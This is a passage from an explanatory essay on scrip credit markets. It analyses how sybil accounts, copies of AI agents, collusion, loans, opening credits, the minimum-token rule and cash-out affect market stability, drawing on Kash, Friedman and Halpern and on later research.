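For example, in the table's third row, a fifth of owners have two sybils each, stop volunteering at 7 units and hold 6.3 on average. A market with no sybils and 6.3 units per agent has an equilibrium in which everyone stops at 7 and 99.8 percent of requests succeed, compared with 82 percent in the market with sybils.

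The theorem does not guarantee that agents will settle on that equilibrium. At 6.3 units per agent, there is also an equilibrium with thresholds of about 23, in which about 88 percent of requests succeed. Even this is better than the result with sybils, and 6.3 units is well below the crash point. The operator also sets the amount of scrip directly but has little control over how many sybils each owner creates.

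### An exception for mixed types

The theorem fails when agents differ in other ways. Kash and colleagues show this by reinterpreting their example. Suppose 40 percent of agents are three times as likely to get a job as the rest because their names are better known, not because they have sybils. The equations are the same as in the table's last row, so only 58 percent of requests succeed. If each of the other agents creates exactly two sybils, all agents become equally likely to get a job and the success rate returns to 80 percent.

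More scrip cannot fully replace the sybils here. Kash and colleagues find that welfare is higher in the market with sybils than in the one without, even when each has its optimal amount of scrip.

They still think this outcome is unlikely in practice, because owners would have to create exactly the right number of sybils. If the lesser-known agents created three sybils each, they would have four entries against the others' three, and the market would be uneven again. No owner has a reason to stop at the number that is best for the market.

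### Changing how the market picks volunteers

Kash and colleagues advise operators who want these gains to change the draw. In the example with well-known names, the operator could give all volunteers equal weight. More generally, an operator could favour volunteers with low balances. Agents would then spend less time without scrip, and more requests would succeed.

Favouring poor agents could also cause a crash, because an agent that can count on getting work as soon as it runs out has less reason to save. Kash and colleagues could not determine whether it would, because their mathematics requires agents to be drawn for work without regard to their balances.

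Later work by Johnson, Simchi-Levi and Sun, *Analyzing Scrip Systems*, supports the advice. They studied the simplest rule of this kind, the minimum-token rule, which gives each job to the available provider with the lowest balance. They prove that for identical agents who can all serve every request, no other selection rule yields higher welfare from the same amount of scrip. This is because the rule keeps balances as even as possible, so fewer requesters run out of scrip.

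If there is an average of one unit of scrip per agent, everyone always volunteers, and the provider is drawn at random, about half the agents in a large market are broke at any time. Johnson and colleagues prove that under the minimum-token rule, no more than one agent is ever broke in the long run, so in a market of 1,000 agents, at most one request in a thousand would fail.

But agents must be willing to do the jobs the rule gives them. In the equilibrium that Johnson and colleagues study, the others never again work for an agent that refuses a job. This threat is enough if agents are patient or if a service benefits the recipient much more than it burdens the provider. Otherwise, some agents would rather leave than work once the amount of scrip passes a certain limit, so the danger that Kash and colleagues saw does not go away entirely. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether another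 rule might work with more scrip and so do better overall. The threat also works only if the others can recognise an agent that has refused, which is doubtful if it can return under a new identity.

In many markets only a few providers can do a given job. Ashlagi, Kerimov and Tamuz (2024), in *The Power of Two in Token Systems*, asked how many the minimum-token rule needs. With kidney exchange between hospitals in mind, they let balances go below zero, so no request fails for lack of scrip, but some participants could build up ever larger debts and others ever larger savings. This happens if only one randomly chosen provider is available for each request, whereas balances stay close to zero if two are available.

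*When do token systems stabilize?* (Sentenac, Yang and Yu, 2026) extends this to markets in which each requester can use only certain providers. No selection rule can keep balances stable unless, for every group of agents, the chance that at least one member is among the available providers is at least as large as the group's share of requests. If this holds for all groups (with a further condition where the two are equal), the minimum-token rule keeps balances stable.

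One extra agent can make a market unstable. In one of their examples, four outer agents can each serve themselves or trade with a fifth agent in the centre, but not with each other, and each request has two candidates to serve it. The outer agents make 100 of every 125 requests, but at least one of them is available to serve only 99 of those 125, so as a group they fall further and further into debt, whatever rule the market uses. With three outer agents instead of four, the market is stable.

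Sentenac and colleagues do not consider sybils or strategic behaviour, but one can infer from their condition when changing the selection rule would help against sybils. Suppose that a market draws two accounts at random as candidates for each job, and that a fifth of owners have three sybils each. These owners then have half of all accounts, so the chance that at least one candidate belongs to an owner without sybils is 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent. This is less than the 80 percent of requests that owners without sybils make, so the condition fails, and even the minimum-token rule cannot stop them from sinking into debt. With two sybils each, the chance is about 82 percent and the rule still works. Drawing more candidates also helps. With five, the chance is 97 percent even if the sybil owners have three sybils each. All this assumes that candidates always accept the job, but a sybil owner with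 plenty of scrip might decline and leave it to someone else.

The minimum-token rule can also give owners a new reason to create sybils, though this too is an inference, since none of these studies lets one owner hold several accounts. The rule compares account balances, so an owner with ten units in a single account has to wait until everyone poorer has had work. If it volunteers with an empty second account instead, it keeps the ten units and goes to the front of the queue. An owner could build up a larger reserve than the others this way. To prevent this, the operator would have to know which accounts belong to the same owner and add up their balances.

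## What changes when the extra identity is a working copy of an AI agent?

A sybil in Kash and colleagues' model changes only its owner's selection weight. A copy of an AI agent can also work while the original is busy, may lower the cost of a job, and may request services for itself. Kash and colleagues did not study copies, so any conclusion about copies drawn from their equations is an inference.

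Most of it runs through one number, which Kash and colleagues call ω:

ω = β × χ / ρ,

or ability times selection weight, divided by request rate. Within a given market, an agent's earning ratio r is proportional to its ω. Doubling either the ability or the weight doubles r, and doubling the request rate halves it.

### Three kinds of extra identity

Suppose the small software company with the code-checking agent opens a second account. The account may be an extra name for the same running program. It may belong to an extra worker, a second instance that does jobs for the company but buys nothing. Or it may belong to a full participant, a second instance with its own project, for which it buys services as often as the original does.

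| Second account | Owner's chance of getting jobs | Owner's requests | Owner's earning ratio | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra name | Doubles | Same | Doubles | Same |
| Extra worker | Doubles | Same | Doubles | Same |
| Full participant | Doubles | Double | Same | One more |

In the model, an extra worker has the same effect as an extra name because chance decides afresh in each round who can serve. An agent that has just taken a job is as likely as any other to be able to take the next, so the model can represent being busy only as a lower β. If the code checker can take only 1 percent of requests because it is usually occupied, a second instance raises that to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. This nearly doubles β, and doubling β has exactly the same effect as doubling χ. In a large market, where some agent is nearly always free, the second instance takes jobs from other agents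 and adds almost nothing to the number of requests served.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes the same possibility in markets that pay real money, where one successful agent can work many jobs at once and might monopolise a market if its reputation is far better than its rivals'. A scrip market limits this because an owner with enough scrip for its own purchases stops volunteering.

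A copy that participates fully adds requests and work in the same proportion, as ordinary population growth does, so the earning ratio doesn't change. Kash and colleagues build their large markets this way, starting with a small base population and adding replicas of every agent in it. They prove that in a large market, the long-run distribution of scrip depends on the money per agent, not on the number of replicas.

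An AI agent could in principle create such participants on its own. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a program that earns money online and, once its capital exceeds a set budget, rents more computing power to run a copy of itself. The copy might keep its own earnings or pay into a shared pool. Scrip alone could not pay for the computing power, since it can't be spent outside the market.

### Which copies call for more scrip?

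A market of 10,000 agents with 80,000 units of scrip has m = 8 units per agent. If 10,000 copies join as full participants with empty balances, m falls to 4. With the illustrative values used earlier, the share of requests that succeed drops from about 92 percent to 80 percent, and the operator should issue another 80,000 units to bring m back to 8.

Halving the price of a job would work as well as issuing scrip to everyone, and Kash and colleagues recommend the price change for growing systems. Issuing scrip to everyone can require a lot of computation across the whole system, and agents may find ways to manipulate the procedure.

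If the 10,000 new accounts are extra names or extra workers, the market still has 10,000 participants with 8 units each and needs no new scrip. An operator who issued another 80,000 units anyway would raise m to 16 and cause a crash, as in the earlier case of the miscounted accounts.

Copies can also leave as fast as they came. Suppose the operator correctly issues 80,000 units for 10,000 copies that participate fully, and a month later their owners switch the copies off and keep the balances. The market is back to 10,000 participants, but it now has 16 units for each of them, and trade stops. The Capitol Hill co-op had a slower version of this problem, because departing couples returned less scrip than they had received on joining. An operator could cancel the balance of each account that closes, but owners would then empty their accounts before closing them.

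Adjusting the price has a weakness here too because, as Kash and colleagues point out, an agent that expects the price of a job to rise has a reason to put off working. In a market that only grows, the price only falls, so there is no reason to wait. But if copies come and go, the price must sometimes rise, and an agent that foresees a rise would do better to wait for it.

The operator sees 20,000 accounts whether the new ones are names, workers or participants. The number of requests is a better guide, because it doubles when full participants join and stays the same when owners only open more accounts. (An owner could still inflate it by buying from itself.)

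Records of the work also don't show whether a copy is a separate participant. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated a market in which sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software served eight customers, who posted 64 route-planning tasks. In one version, each copy entered as an independent supplier with its own account, and the market ended with 40 participants. In another, the original owner licensed the copied skill, and a temporary program without an account carried out each task and then disappeared. That market ended with 24 participants, plus 64 temporary programs. A third version treated copies as successors that shared their originals' duties, and again had 40 participants. Each task followed the same path and finished at the same time in all three versions. Every task succeeded and the simulation left out incentives, so it shows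 how participant counts can differ for the same work, but not how owners would behave.

Lawyers also find it hard to count AI agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to repair a slow internet connection, and ask whether these are eighteen agents or one. For the money supply, the useful question is only how many of the eighteen will continue to need paid services. Probably none of the copies will, since they exist only to finish one errand for one user.

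### Copies tend to fail at the same tasks

So far, an extra worker has been able to take jobs that the original was too busy to take. But an exact copy lacks any skill, password or dataset that the original lacks.

The model assumes that each agent's ability to serve a request is independent of every other agent's. If each of 100 unrelated agents can serve 1 percent of requests, the chance that at least one can serve a given request is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. The chance rises to 87 percent with 200 such agents and to nearly 100 percent with 1,000. But if 100 identical copies can all serve the same 1 percent of requests, the chance may stay near 1 percent, and another 900 copies would not raise it.

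Kash and colleagues expected only small correlations to be harmless, but the correlation among copies can be almost total. The formula for social welfare leaves out requests that nobody can serve, because a large market of independent agents has hardly any. If 10,000 agents ran only ten different models, and each model could do 1 percent of tasks independently of the others, the market could serve fewer than 10 percent of requests, however much scrip there was.

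Real copies are not quite so uniform, because language models choose their words partly at random and a second try may succeed where the first failed. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed records of models that attempted the same problems many times. In one record, a small model tried each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times, and a single try succeeded about 27 percent of the time. If the tries were independent, two would solve 47 percent of the problems and 256 would solve practically all of them. The correlation between tries was 0.40, which implies that two tries would solve only 39 percent. All 256 tries together solved 88 percent.

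The correlation came almost entirely from differences in difficulty between problems. Extra copies therefore help only with tasks at which a model sometimes succeeds. Bay and Yearick also found that a right answer is easier to produce than to recognise. The most common of the 256 answers was correct for only 45 percent of the problems. A buyer who hired many copies would need a way to check their work, such as running a program against a set of tests. The models in these records are weak by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models fail at fewer tasks, but their copies would still tend to fail at the same tasks as each other.

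Agents built on different models are not fully independent either. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because forecasters who all call an event unlikely are all wrong when it happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that any measure of excess agreement depends on which models and questions the researchers choose. The zero correlation in the scrip model is clearly too low, but none of these figures can simply replace it.

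*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still lower social welfare, because everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes. Similarly, each owner in a scrip market might do best to copy the most capable agent available, which would leave very little variety among the market's thousands of providers.

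### Cheaper work raises thresholds

A copy may also lower α, the cost of doing a job. An agent that stops its own project to check somebody else's code pays for the computing and loses time. If a copy does the job instead, the agent pays only for the computing.

The earlier threshold condition, α ≤ γ × E[d^J], holds at larger balances when α is smaller, so the agent keeps volunteering for longer. One of Kash and colleagues' examples has two types of agent that differ only in α, the cost of work. Agents with an α of 0.05 stop volunteering at 20 units of scrip, and those with an α of 0.15 stop at 13. Patience in that example is 0.95, so a benefit of 1 shrinks to 0.15 in about 37 periods and to 0.05 in about 58. Agents with the smaller α are therefore willing to earn scrip that they will not need until much later.

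In the market of 10,000 agents with m = 4, each halving of the cost adds about seven units to the threshold. This has little effect there, since few agents ever save that much. It matters more when scrip is plentiful, because trade lasts only while the threshold exceeds the amount of scrip per agent. If every agent's cost fell from 0.08 to 0.04, the market would crash at between 12 and 13 units per agent instead of just over 10. Copies that lower the cost of work for everyone therefore give the operator more room for error in how much scrip to issue. If only some owners have lower costs, they save more than the others and, when scrip is plentiful enough for thresholds to matter, leave less of it in circulation.

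### Copies that share their scrip

An owner with several full participants can let them all spend from one balance, which makes them a colluding group. Kash and colleagues assume at first that all members of such a group have the same type and that each volunteers only for jobs it can do itself.

It doesn't matter which member earns or spends a unit. The whole group volunteers when its pool is below a common threshold, and otherwise no member does. This threshold is lower than the sum of the members' separate thresholds, because ten agents together are less likely to make eighty requests in quick succession than one agent is to make eight.

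The earlier formula shows how much pooling helps. With r = 1 and a threshold of 8, an agent on its own is broke one ninth of the time. Two agents with a common threshold of 16 are broke one seventeenth of the time. Ten agents could use a common threshold of 40, half the sum of their separate thresholds, and be broke only one forty-first of the time.

Members can also serve each other, in which case the group loses α but saves a unit of scrip. Saving a unit is worth as much as earning one, so the group should serve its own members whenever it would work for an outsider. Larger groups can do this more often. With β at 0.01 and independent abilities, some other member can do a given job 9 percent of the time in a group of ten and 63 percent in a group of a hundred.

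Kash and colleagues find that the effects on outsiders pass through three phases as groups grow:

1. Small groups buy nearly everything from outsiders. Because they share their scrip, they work less often than the same agents would separately, so everybody else finds it easier to earn. All agents gain.
2. Larger groups serve many of their own requests. They gain from this, but outsiders get fewer paid jobs. Outsiders still tend to be better off than they would be without any collusion, since there is less competition for the jobs that remain.
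3. Very large groups rarely need scrip at all, so they use a very low threshold and seldom compete for work. Outsiders' position improves again.

Owners of many sybils also use low thresholds, which benefits other agents, but this benefit disappears when more owners add sybils and start competing. In colluding groups, the benefit grows with the amount of collusion because members actually need less scrip. Kash and colleagues conclude that operators should generally encourage collusion. However, they warn that agents who find scrip easy to earn save less of it, so collusion can cause a crash if the operator does not reduce the money per agent.

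They expected most groups to be small, because members are tempted to spend from the pool without working for it. Copies under one owner may not have this problem, so much larger groups are plausible. (Modeling an owner that decides for all of them is a separate problem for game theory.) But identical copies gain little from serving each other, since they all lack the same skills. Such a group would stay close to the first phase however large it became, and its pooling would then be good for everyone.

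### Copies that pass jobs to each other

The favourable results depend on members volunteering only for jobs they can do themselves. Kash and colleagues warn that if members can accept jobs and hand them to a partner, they act as sybils for one another, with the same consequences.

They thought members were unlikely to relay files for each other, because a user might not accept a download from an unexpected source and fetching a file only to send it on would be wasteful. They considered relaying easy for computation, where the member that wins the job can forward the input to a partner and return the partner's answer. Most work that AI agents sell is computation of this kind. A requester that sends in a program and receives a list of errors cannot tell which instance found them.

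Passing jobs between instances can raise a company's chance of getting work more than adding accounts alone. Suppose the software company has two instances, each with its own account and each free for 1 percent of requests. If each account volunteers only when its own instance is free, the company has twice its original chance of getting work. If both accounts volunteer whenever either instance is free, and pass the job to the free one, the company has two entries in the draw for 1.99 percent of requests, or about four times its original chance.

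The effect is larger when agents have different skills. In a market of 10,000 agents that can each do an independent 1 percent of tasks, 100 colluders would win 1 percent of the jobs if everybody volunteered only for tasks they could do themselves. If the colluders pass jobs to one another, the group can do any task that at least one member can do, which is 63 percent of all tasks. All 100 enter the draw for each of those tasks, against about 99 outsiders. They could then win nearly a third of all jobs, though they would stop volunteering once their pool was full.

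Identical copies gain nothing from passing jobs to one another when skill is what limits them, but they gain a great deal when they are busy at different times, as does a varied group of agents. An operator who knows which accounts belong to the same owner could let them share a balance but give them only one entry in each draw. This would keep the benefits of shared scrip without the harm of extra entries.

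### When an agent can serve itself

In the model a requester never serves its own request, but an AI agent with spare computing power can often start a copy of itself and give it the task. This gives the agent an outside option, a way to get service without paying scrip.

Kash and colleagues analysed the case in which each request has a chance a of being served free, outside the market. They had altruists in mind but note that the result covers any occasional free alternative. For identical agents, social welfare per request is

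a × γ + (1 − a) × (1 − share of agents with no money) × (γ − α).

They prove that this rises with a as long as trade continues. A free service is worth more than a paid one because no other agent in the market bears its cost. The remaining paid requests also do at least as well as before. Chances to earn and to spend both fall by the factor 1 − a, so the earning ratio stays the same, but each unit of scrip goes unspent for longer. Agents therefore have less reason to save, and they lower their thresholds.

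Lower thresholds eventually make the market crash, sooner if there is a lot of scrip. Suppose half of all requests become free in the market of 10,000 agents. With m = 4, trade continues and welfare per request rises from about 0.74 to 0.88. With m = 8, trade collapses and only the free requests succeed, so welfare falls from about 0.85 to 0.50. To prevent this, Kash and colleagues propose reducing the amount of scrip as free service spreads.

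Copies are not free, however. In Gurney and Morstatter's simulation, 32 planners had to share four slots of computing time, so copying the skill did nothing to relieve the shortage of hardware. Arbel and colleagues likewise treat computing power as the resource that no AI agent can do without. Let c be the cost of serving oneself with a copy. If an agent can always do this, running out of scrip no longer costs it the whole benefit γ, since it can pay c and get the service anyway. The threshold condition then becomes, by inference,

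α ≤ c × E[d^J].

With α = 0.08 and c = 0.2, an agent will work for a unit of scrip only if it expects to need it within about 30 periods, compared with 83 when it has no alternative. If c is no greater than α, it never volunteers. An agent surrounded by exact copies of itself may be in this position, because it could produce anything they sell using the same amount of computation. A scrip market among such agents would close, but no agent would be worse off, because each could get every service using no more computation than before. The loss in the example with m = 8 arises because agents can replace the market for only half of what they need.

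Altruists are an extreme case of the same effect. In Kash and colleagues' earlier example, so few of them are enough to end paid work because they make scrip worth less than the cost of earning it. Each altruist can serve 1 percent of requests, so with A altruists a request goes unserved with probability 0.99^A, and scrip helps an agent only with those requests. At a patience of 0.9999 per day, a benefit of 1 every day forever is worth 10,000 today, so all the scrip an agent could earn is worth at most 10,000 × 0.99^A. This falls below 0.1, the cost of a single job, once A exceeds about 1,145.

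A company could start 1,146 copies of an agent that worked for free, perhaps to advertise it, and pay only for the computing. Whether this would end paid work depends again on the correlation between the tasks the copies can do. If they can all do the same 1 percent of tasks, 99 percent of requests still need a paid provider, and a equals 0.01. To end paid work, the company would have to provide many different agents for free, or one that could do nearly everything.

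## Which credit rules survive cheap identities?

A company that can start a thousand copies of an agent can also open a thousand accounts, but it would gain little by doing so in the scrip market described so far. Accounts open with a balance of zero and cannot go into debt, the draw for jobs ignores how much they hold, and their scrip buys nothing outside the market. Relaxing any of these rules would give owners a new use for extra identities, though an operator might have good reasons to do it. Starting balances would let newcomers spend on their first day, loans would help agents that are briefly broke, giving work to the poorest accounts would spread scrip more evenly, and credits that can be exchanged for money would attract more providers.

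### Opening credits

An opening credit lets a newcomer buy a service before doing any work. If the credit covers three services, an owner can open an account, buy all three, abandon the account and open another, without ever working. Kash and colleagues therefore have newcomers join with no money.

Opening credits also add to the money supply. Suppose each owner in the market of 10,000 agents with 8 units each opens one extra account, spends its three opening units and abandons it. The total rises from 80,000 units to 110,000, or 11 per agent, and trade stops, because the crash comes between 10.25 and 10.5 units per agent. An operator who counted accounts would see 20,000 with an average of 5.5 units each, and might conclude that scrip had become scarce.

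Starting at zero does disadvantage honest newcomers. In the model, with four units per agent and the illustrative values used earlier, an agent gets about four chances to earn for every five services it wants, so on average 1.25 of a newcomer's requests fail before it earns its first unit. Over its first few hundred requests, it receives about four fewer services than an agent that started with the average balance of four, because it has to build up the same reserve from its own earnings. A program that makes thousands of requests a day would get through this stage within hours, but an agent created for a single errand would have to spend from its owner's balance.

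### Why newcomers pay for distrust

Some cost of this kind is unavoidable wherever people can drop a bad record. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how well a community can treat newcomers when anybody can come back as one. (Eric Friedman is also one of the three authors of the scrip model.)

In their game, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats a partner who cooperates, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done in the past. After each period, a share τ of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers replaces them.

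Players with permanent names can easily sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous period. If new names are free, a player can cheat, keep the extra payoff of 1 and return under a new name. Threatening to stop cooperating permanently after any act of cheating would deter everyone, but a single mistake would then end all cooperation, and in a large population someone makes a mistake in almost every period.

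Newcomers can instead pay their dues. They cooperate with veterans, and in a share q of periods the veterans cheat them. The dues must cancel the gain of 1 from cheating and starting again. A cheat is still in the game next period with probability 1 − τ. In a period when veterans collect dues, it then loses 2 if it meets a veteran, because it gets −1 instead of 1. If it meets another newcomer it loses 1, because as a veteran it could have collected dues itself. Since newcomers make up a share τ of the players, the expected loss is q(1 − τ)(2 − τ), and setting this equal to 1 gives

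q = 1 / ((1 − τ)(2 − τ)).

If 10 percent of players leave each period (τ = 0.1), veterans must collect dues in 58 percent of periods. A newcomer then expects to lose 0.05 in its first period, while a veteran expects to gain 1.06. Each act of cheating reduces the pair's total gain by one unit, so the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − τ/(2 − τ), or about 0.95. These figures leave out small corrections for mistakes.

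Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which veterans collect dues from newcomers. Veterans must expect, on average, to do enough better than newcomers that starting over is unattractive. Transferring something from newcomers to veterans creates that difference with the least overall loss. Making newcomers begin with small stakes loses more, because the newcomers give up something that no veteran gains. Waiving the dues after a period without cheating helps little, since a large population has hardly any such periods.

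People had already learned to make newcomers take more of the risk. Sellers on eBay shipped to veterans at once but waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without an established reputation had to send first.

A scrip market also charges newcomers dues if it starts them at zero, though this comparison is an inference. If the operator lowers the price of a job to make room for newcomers, existing balances buy more, so veterans gain what newcomers go without. The dues are just large enough to stop owners from abandoning accounts, because a new account starts empty and no account can be worth less than that. They do not deter bad work, which Kash, Friedman and Halpern exclude by assuming that every job is done properly. A provider that cheats its customers can still spend its balance and return under a new name.

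An entry fee could replace the dues, but it would exclude some honest participants. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, rich players care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones, and a tenth of players leave each period. The fee would have to be about 111 to outweigh a gain of 1 for a rich player. A poor player stays for ten periods on average and gains at most 10 in total, so it would never join. A large firm and a hobbyist running AI agents might differ as much in how they value money. Friedman and Resnick preferred identifiers that each person can obtain only once, which exclude nobody but require someone to check each applicant's identity.

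### Loans and negative balances

An agent that runs out of scrip misses services it could soon have paid for. Colluding agents avoid this by pooling their scrip, which in effect lets each of them have a negative balance. Kash and colleagues suggest that loans at a suitable interest rate would do the same for agents without partners. Borrowers would also keep buying from the rest of the market, whereas a large colluding group serves many of its own requests. Kash and colleagues did not design a loan system, and they warn that it would have to stop agents from escaping their debts by taking new identities.

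The model implies that interest-free loans have the same effect as extra scrip, as long as everyone repays. Suppose every agent may let its balance fall to −L. An agent at −L cannot buy, just as an agent at zero could not before, so the market behaves exactly as if every agent held L more units. In a market with four units per agent, a credit limit of 4 would raise the share of requests that succeed from 80 to about 92 percent, but with eight units per agent, a limit of 3 would cause a crash.

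A market with loans does not need to issue scrip. Everyone can start with a balance of zero, and each service lowers the buyer's balance by one unit and raises the provider's by one, so balances always sum to zero. Ashlagi and colleagues studied markets of this kind, but without a credit limit.

When identities are cheap, an owner can get a new credit line by opening a new account. With a credit limit of L, the owner can buy L services, abandon the account with a balance of −L and open another. After abandoning s accounts, the owner has received sL services without doing any work. For example, in a market of 1,000 agents with a credit limit of 5, an outsider who uses up 200 accounts receives 1,000 services, an average of one from each agent.

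| | Accounts | Balance of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned by the outsider | 200 | −5 | −1,000 |
| Everyone else | 1,000 | +1 on average | +1,000 |

The other agents have done 1,000 jobs for the outsider and hold 1,000 units that no debtor will work off. They may not notice, because they can spend these units like any others. The result is the same as if the operator had printed 1,000 units and given them to the outsider.

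The new scrip helps at first because fewer agents are broke, but it brings the market closer to a crash. A market of 10,000 agents with a credit limit of 8 and no other scrip behaves like one with 8 units per agent. If 3,200 owners each abandon an account at −8 and start again at zero, the accounts still in use hold 2.56 units on average. That is 10.56 above the lowest balance allowed, and trade stops.

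### What would make borrowers repay?

A modest fee for each identity can make serial default less profitable than working. With the same illustrative values and a credit limit of 8, an owner that repeatedly defaults and abandons its accounts has all its requests served and pays one fee for every eight. An owner that works has 92 percent of its requests served, at a cost of 0.08 each, and gains about 0.85 per request. Before the fee, defaulting gains about 0.15 more per request, so a fee above 8 × 0.15, or about 1.2, removes the advantage. That is slightly more than the value of one service. The fee can be this low because the example assumes that providing a service costs little. If a job cost the provider half of what the buyer gained, the fee would have to be more than 4.

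A joining fee cannot deter an agent that plans to leave for good, however, because the agent has already paid it. This matters little if participants stay for years, but owners may switch off copies of an AI agent after an hour. A refundable deposit would work better. To clear a debt of eight units, an agent must do eight jobs at a cost of 0.08 each, so it would rather repay than lose a deposit worth more than 0.64. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees to deposits because somebody has to decide when a player should lose a deposit for misbehaving. This objection is weaker in a scrip market, where the ledger already shows who is in debt.

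Sentenac and colleagues describe a similar 2026 design for trading favours among participants who come and go. It limits how many tokens anyone can hold and uses money payments when a participant reaches a limit or leaves. These payments help only if the operator can collect them from an owner that has closed its account.

An operator could instead start every account with no credit and raise the limit as the account does more work. If the limit is a tenth of the jobs done, an owner must do ten jobs before they can leave owing one unit, so this is another form of dues. But an owner with two accounts could have them buy from each other, passing the same unit back and forth a hundred times, and each account would then show fifty jobs. The random draw of providers makes this difficult when many others volunteer, but it is easy in a market where requesters choose their providers, as buyers of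 AI services usually do.

### Giving each job to the lowest balance

The minimum-token rule gave the highest welfare in Johnson and colleagues' model because it evens out balances without grants or loans. Ashlagi and colleagues showed that when few providers are available, the rule needs only two random candidates for each job.

The second candidate keeps balances much closer to their starting point. With only one candidate, each balance is a random walk. In a market of 100 agents, balances would typically lie about 14 units from their starting point after 100 requests per agent, and about 140 units away after 10,000 requests per agent. With two candidates, the long-run chance that an agent is more than M units from its starting point is at most proportional to 1/M, and in very large markets it shrinks exponentially as M grows. The same effect occurs in load balancing, where sending each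 task to the less busy of two random servers keeps the longest queue much shorter than picking one server at random. In Ashlagi and colleagues' simulations with data from the National Kidney Registry, an American kidney exchange, balances stayed near their starting point even though the hospitals differed widely in size.

The owner of an AI agent can open extra accounts to try to improve its place in the queue, while a hospital cannot duplicate itself this way. Any claim about how this would affect the rule is an inference.

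Suppose 100 owners have one account each and the market draws two candidates for each job. Each owner is a candidate for 1 − 0.99², or 2 percent, of jobs. If one owner adds nine identities, it has 10 of the 109 accounts and is a candidate for 1 − (99/109)², or 17.5 percent, of jobs.

The job goes to the poorer of the two candidates drawn. An owner that keeps its savings in a separate account can volunteer with nearly empty ones and get almost every job it is drawn for and wants. This owner waits about six rounds for a job, while an honest agent with the lowest balance in the original market waits about 50. Banning transfers between accounts would help only a little, because an owner with twenty units could still hold them in ten accounts that each rank alongside agents with two units.

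Slightly more identities can make balances unstable under any selection rule. The stability condition that Sentenac and colleagues proved requires the other 99 owners, who make 99 percent of requests, to have at least one candidate in more than 99 percent of rounds. If the sybil owner adds ten identities, it has 11 of 110 accounts and both candidates belong to it in 1 percent of rounds, so the condition fails. With more than ten, a sybil owner that accepted every job would earn faster than it spends under any rule, and the others would sink into debt.

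In general, with two candidates for each job, the number of extra identities one owner needs is the square root of the number of owners, which is 10 in a market of 100 owners and 100 in a market of 10,000. Drawing more candidates raises this number quickly. With five candidates, an owner in the market of 10,000 would need almost 1,900.

The minimum-token rule is vulnerable because it favors new accounts instead of charging them dues. In Friedman and Resnick's game, cooperation lasts only if a new name is worth less than an old one. Where balances cannot go below zero, no account can have less than a new one, so a new account goes straight to the front of the queue for work. The operator could make new accounts wait before they join the queue, but honest newcomers would then have no scrip and no way to earn any. Johnson, Simchi-Levi and Sun rely on a penalty for refusing a job, which new names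 also undermine. Ashlagi and colleagues cite later work by Bo and others that doesn't need punishments, but an owner would still gain from having several accounts with low balances.

### Credits that can be cashed out

Agents in the model stop working at a threshold only because they cannot exchange their scrip for money. An agent that could sell a unit of scrip for more than the job costs it would have no reason to stop.

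Owners who can cash out therefore resemble the agents that Kash, Friedman and Halpern call hoarders, who volunteer for every job however much scrip they have. The three researchers had in mind people who collect things for their own sake. For example, contributors to SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' computers to search for signals from extraterrestrial life, competed for places in its rankings, and some sent in fake results to rise faster.

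Kash and colleagues prove that with a fixed amount of scrip, social welfare never rises as the share of hoarders grows. Hoarders keep scrip that others would have spent, so more of the others are broke. But hoarders also make a crash impossible, because they are always willing to work. The operator can therefore issue more scrip to replace what they hold. Taken literally, the model implies that the best amount of scrip is infinite. Kash and colleagues attribute this to their unrealistic assumption that hoarders would keep collecting scrip however easy it was to get.

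The assumption is more realistic for credits with a cash value. As long as a credit sells for more than a job costs to do, someone will do the job, so an excess of credits cannot stop trade. The operator has this protection only if it is ready to buy back the credits it issues or relies on someone else to buy them.

An agent that works only for cash also drains scrip faster than a hoarder who still buys services. Suppose 10,000 agents have four units each, and 100 of them buy nothing and redeem every unit they earn. Suppose also that the operator destroys the redeemed units. By a rough calculation, the average balance of the other agents falls from four to two in about 270 periods, and the share of their requests that succeed falls from 80 to 67 percent. If each of the 100 has nine sybils, the same decline takes about 30 periods. The operator would have to keep issuing scrip to replace the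 redeemed units.

The main reason to expect few sybils is that an owner wants credits only for its own requests. Convertible credits also remove this limit, because the owner can sell the credits it doesn't use. In a large market, a seller earns almost as much from its fiftieth account as from its second.

A fee for each identity can then use up nearly all of the owners' profit. Suppose 100 owners compete for jobs that yield a total profit of $100 a day, and each account costs one cent a day. An owner with w of the W accounts earns 100 × w/W dollars a day, so one more account adds about 100 × (W − w)/W² dollars. Owners keep adding accounts until this equals one cent. If all the owners are alike, W = 100w, so w = 99. Each owner spends 99 cents a day on accounts to earn one dollar, and gets no more work than if everyone had a single account.

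Raising the fee to ten cents would reduce the number to about ten accounts per owner, but each owner would still spend 99 cents. Only a fee of about 99 cents, nearly an owner's whole profit, would bring everyone back to one account. If owners pay the fee in money, the operator can at least use it. If they pay by solving a puzzle, they waste almost all their profit on computing.

Cashing out also makes abuse of the other rules more profitable. In an ordinary scrip market, an owner that exploits opening credits or loans can stop once it has all the services it wants. If it can sell the scrip, it can continue for as long as the operator lets it open accounts. If each account had come with an opening credit of three units, the researcher who registered 500,000 accounts on Moltbook could have collected 1.5 million units. Under the minimum-token rule, an owner that redeems each unit as soon as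 it earns it always has an empty account, so it keeps priority over everyone who saves.

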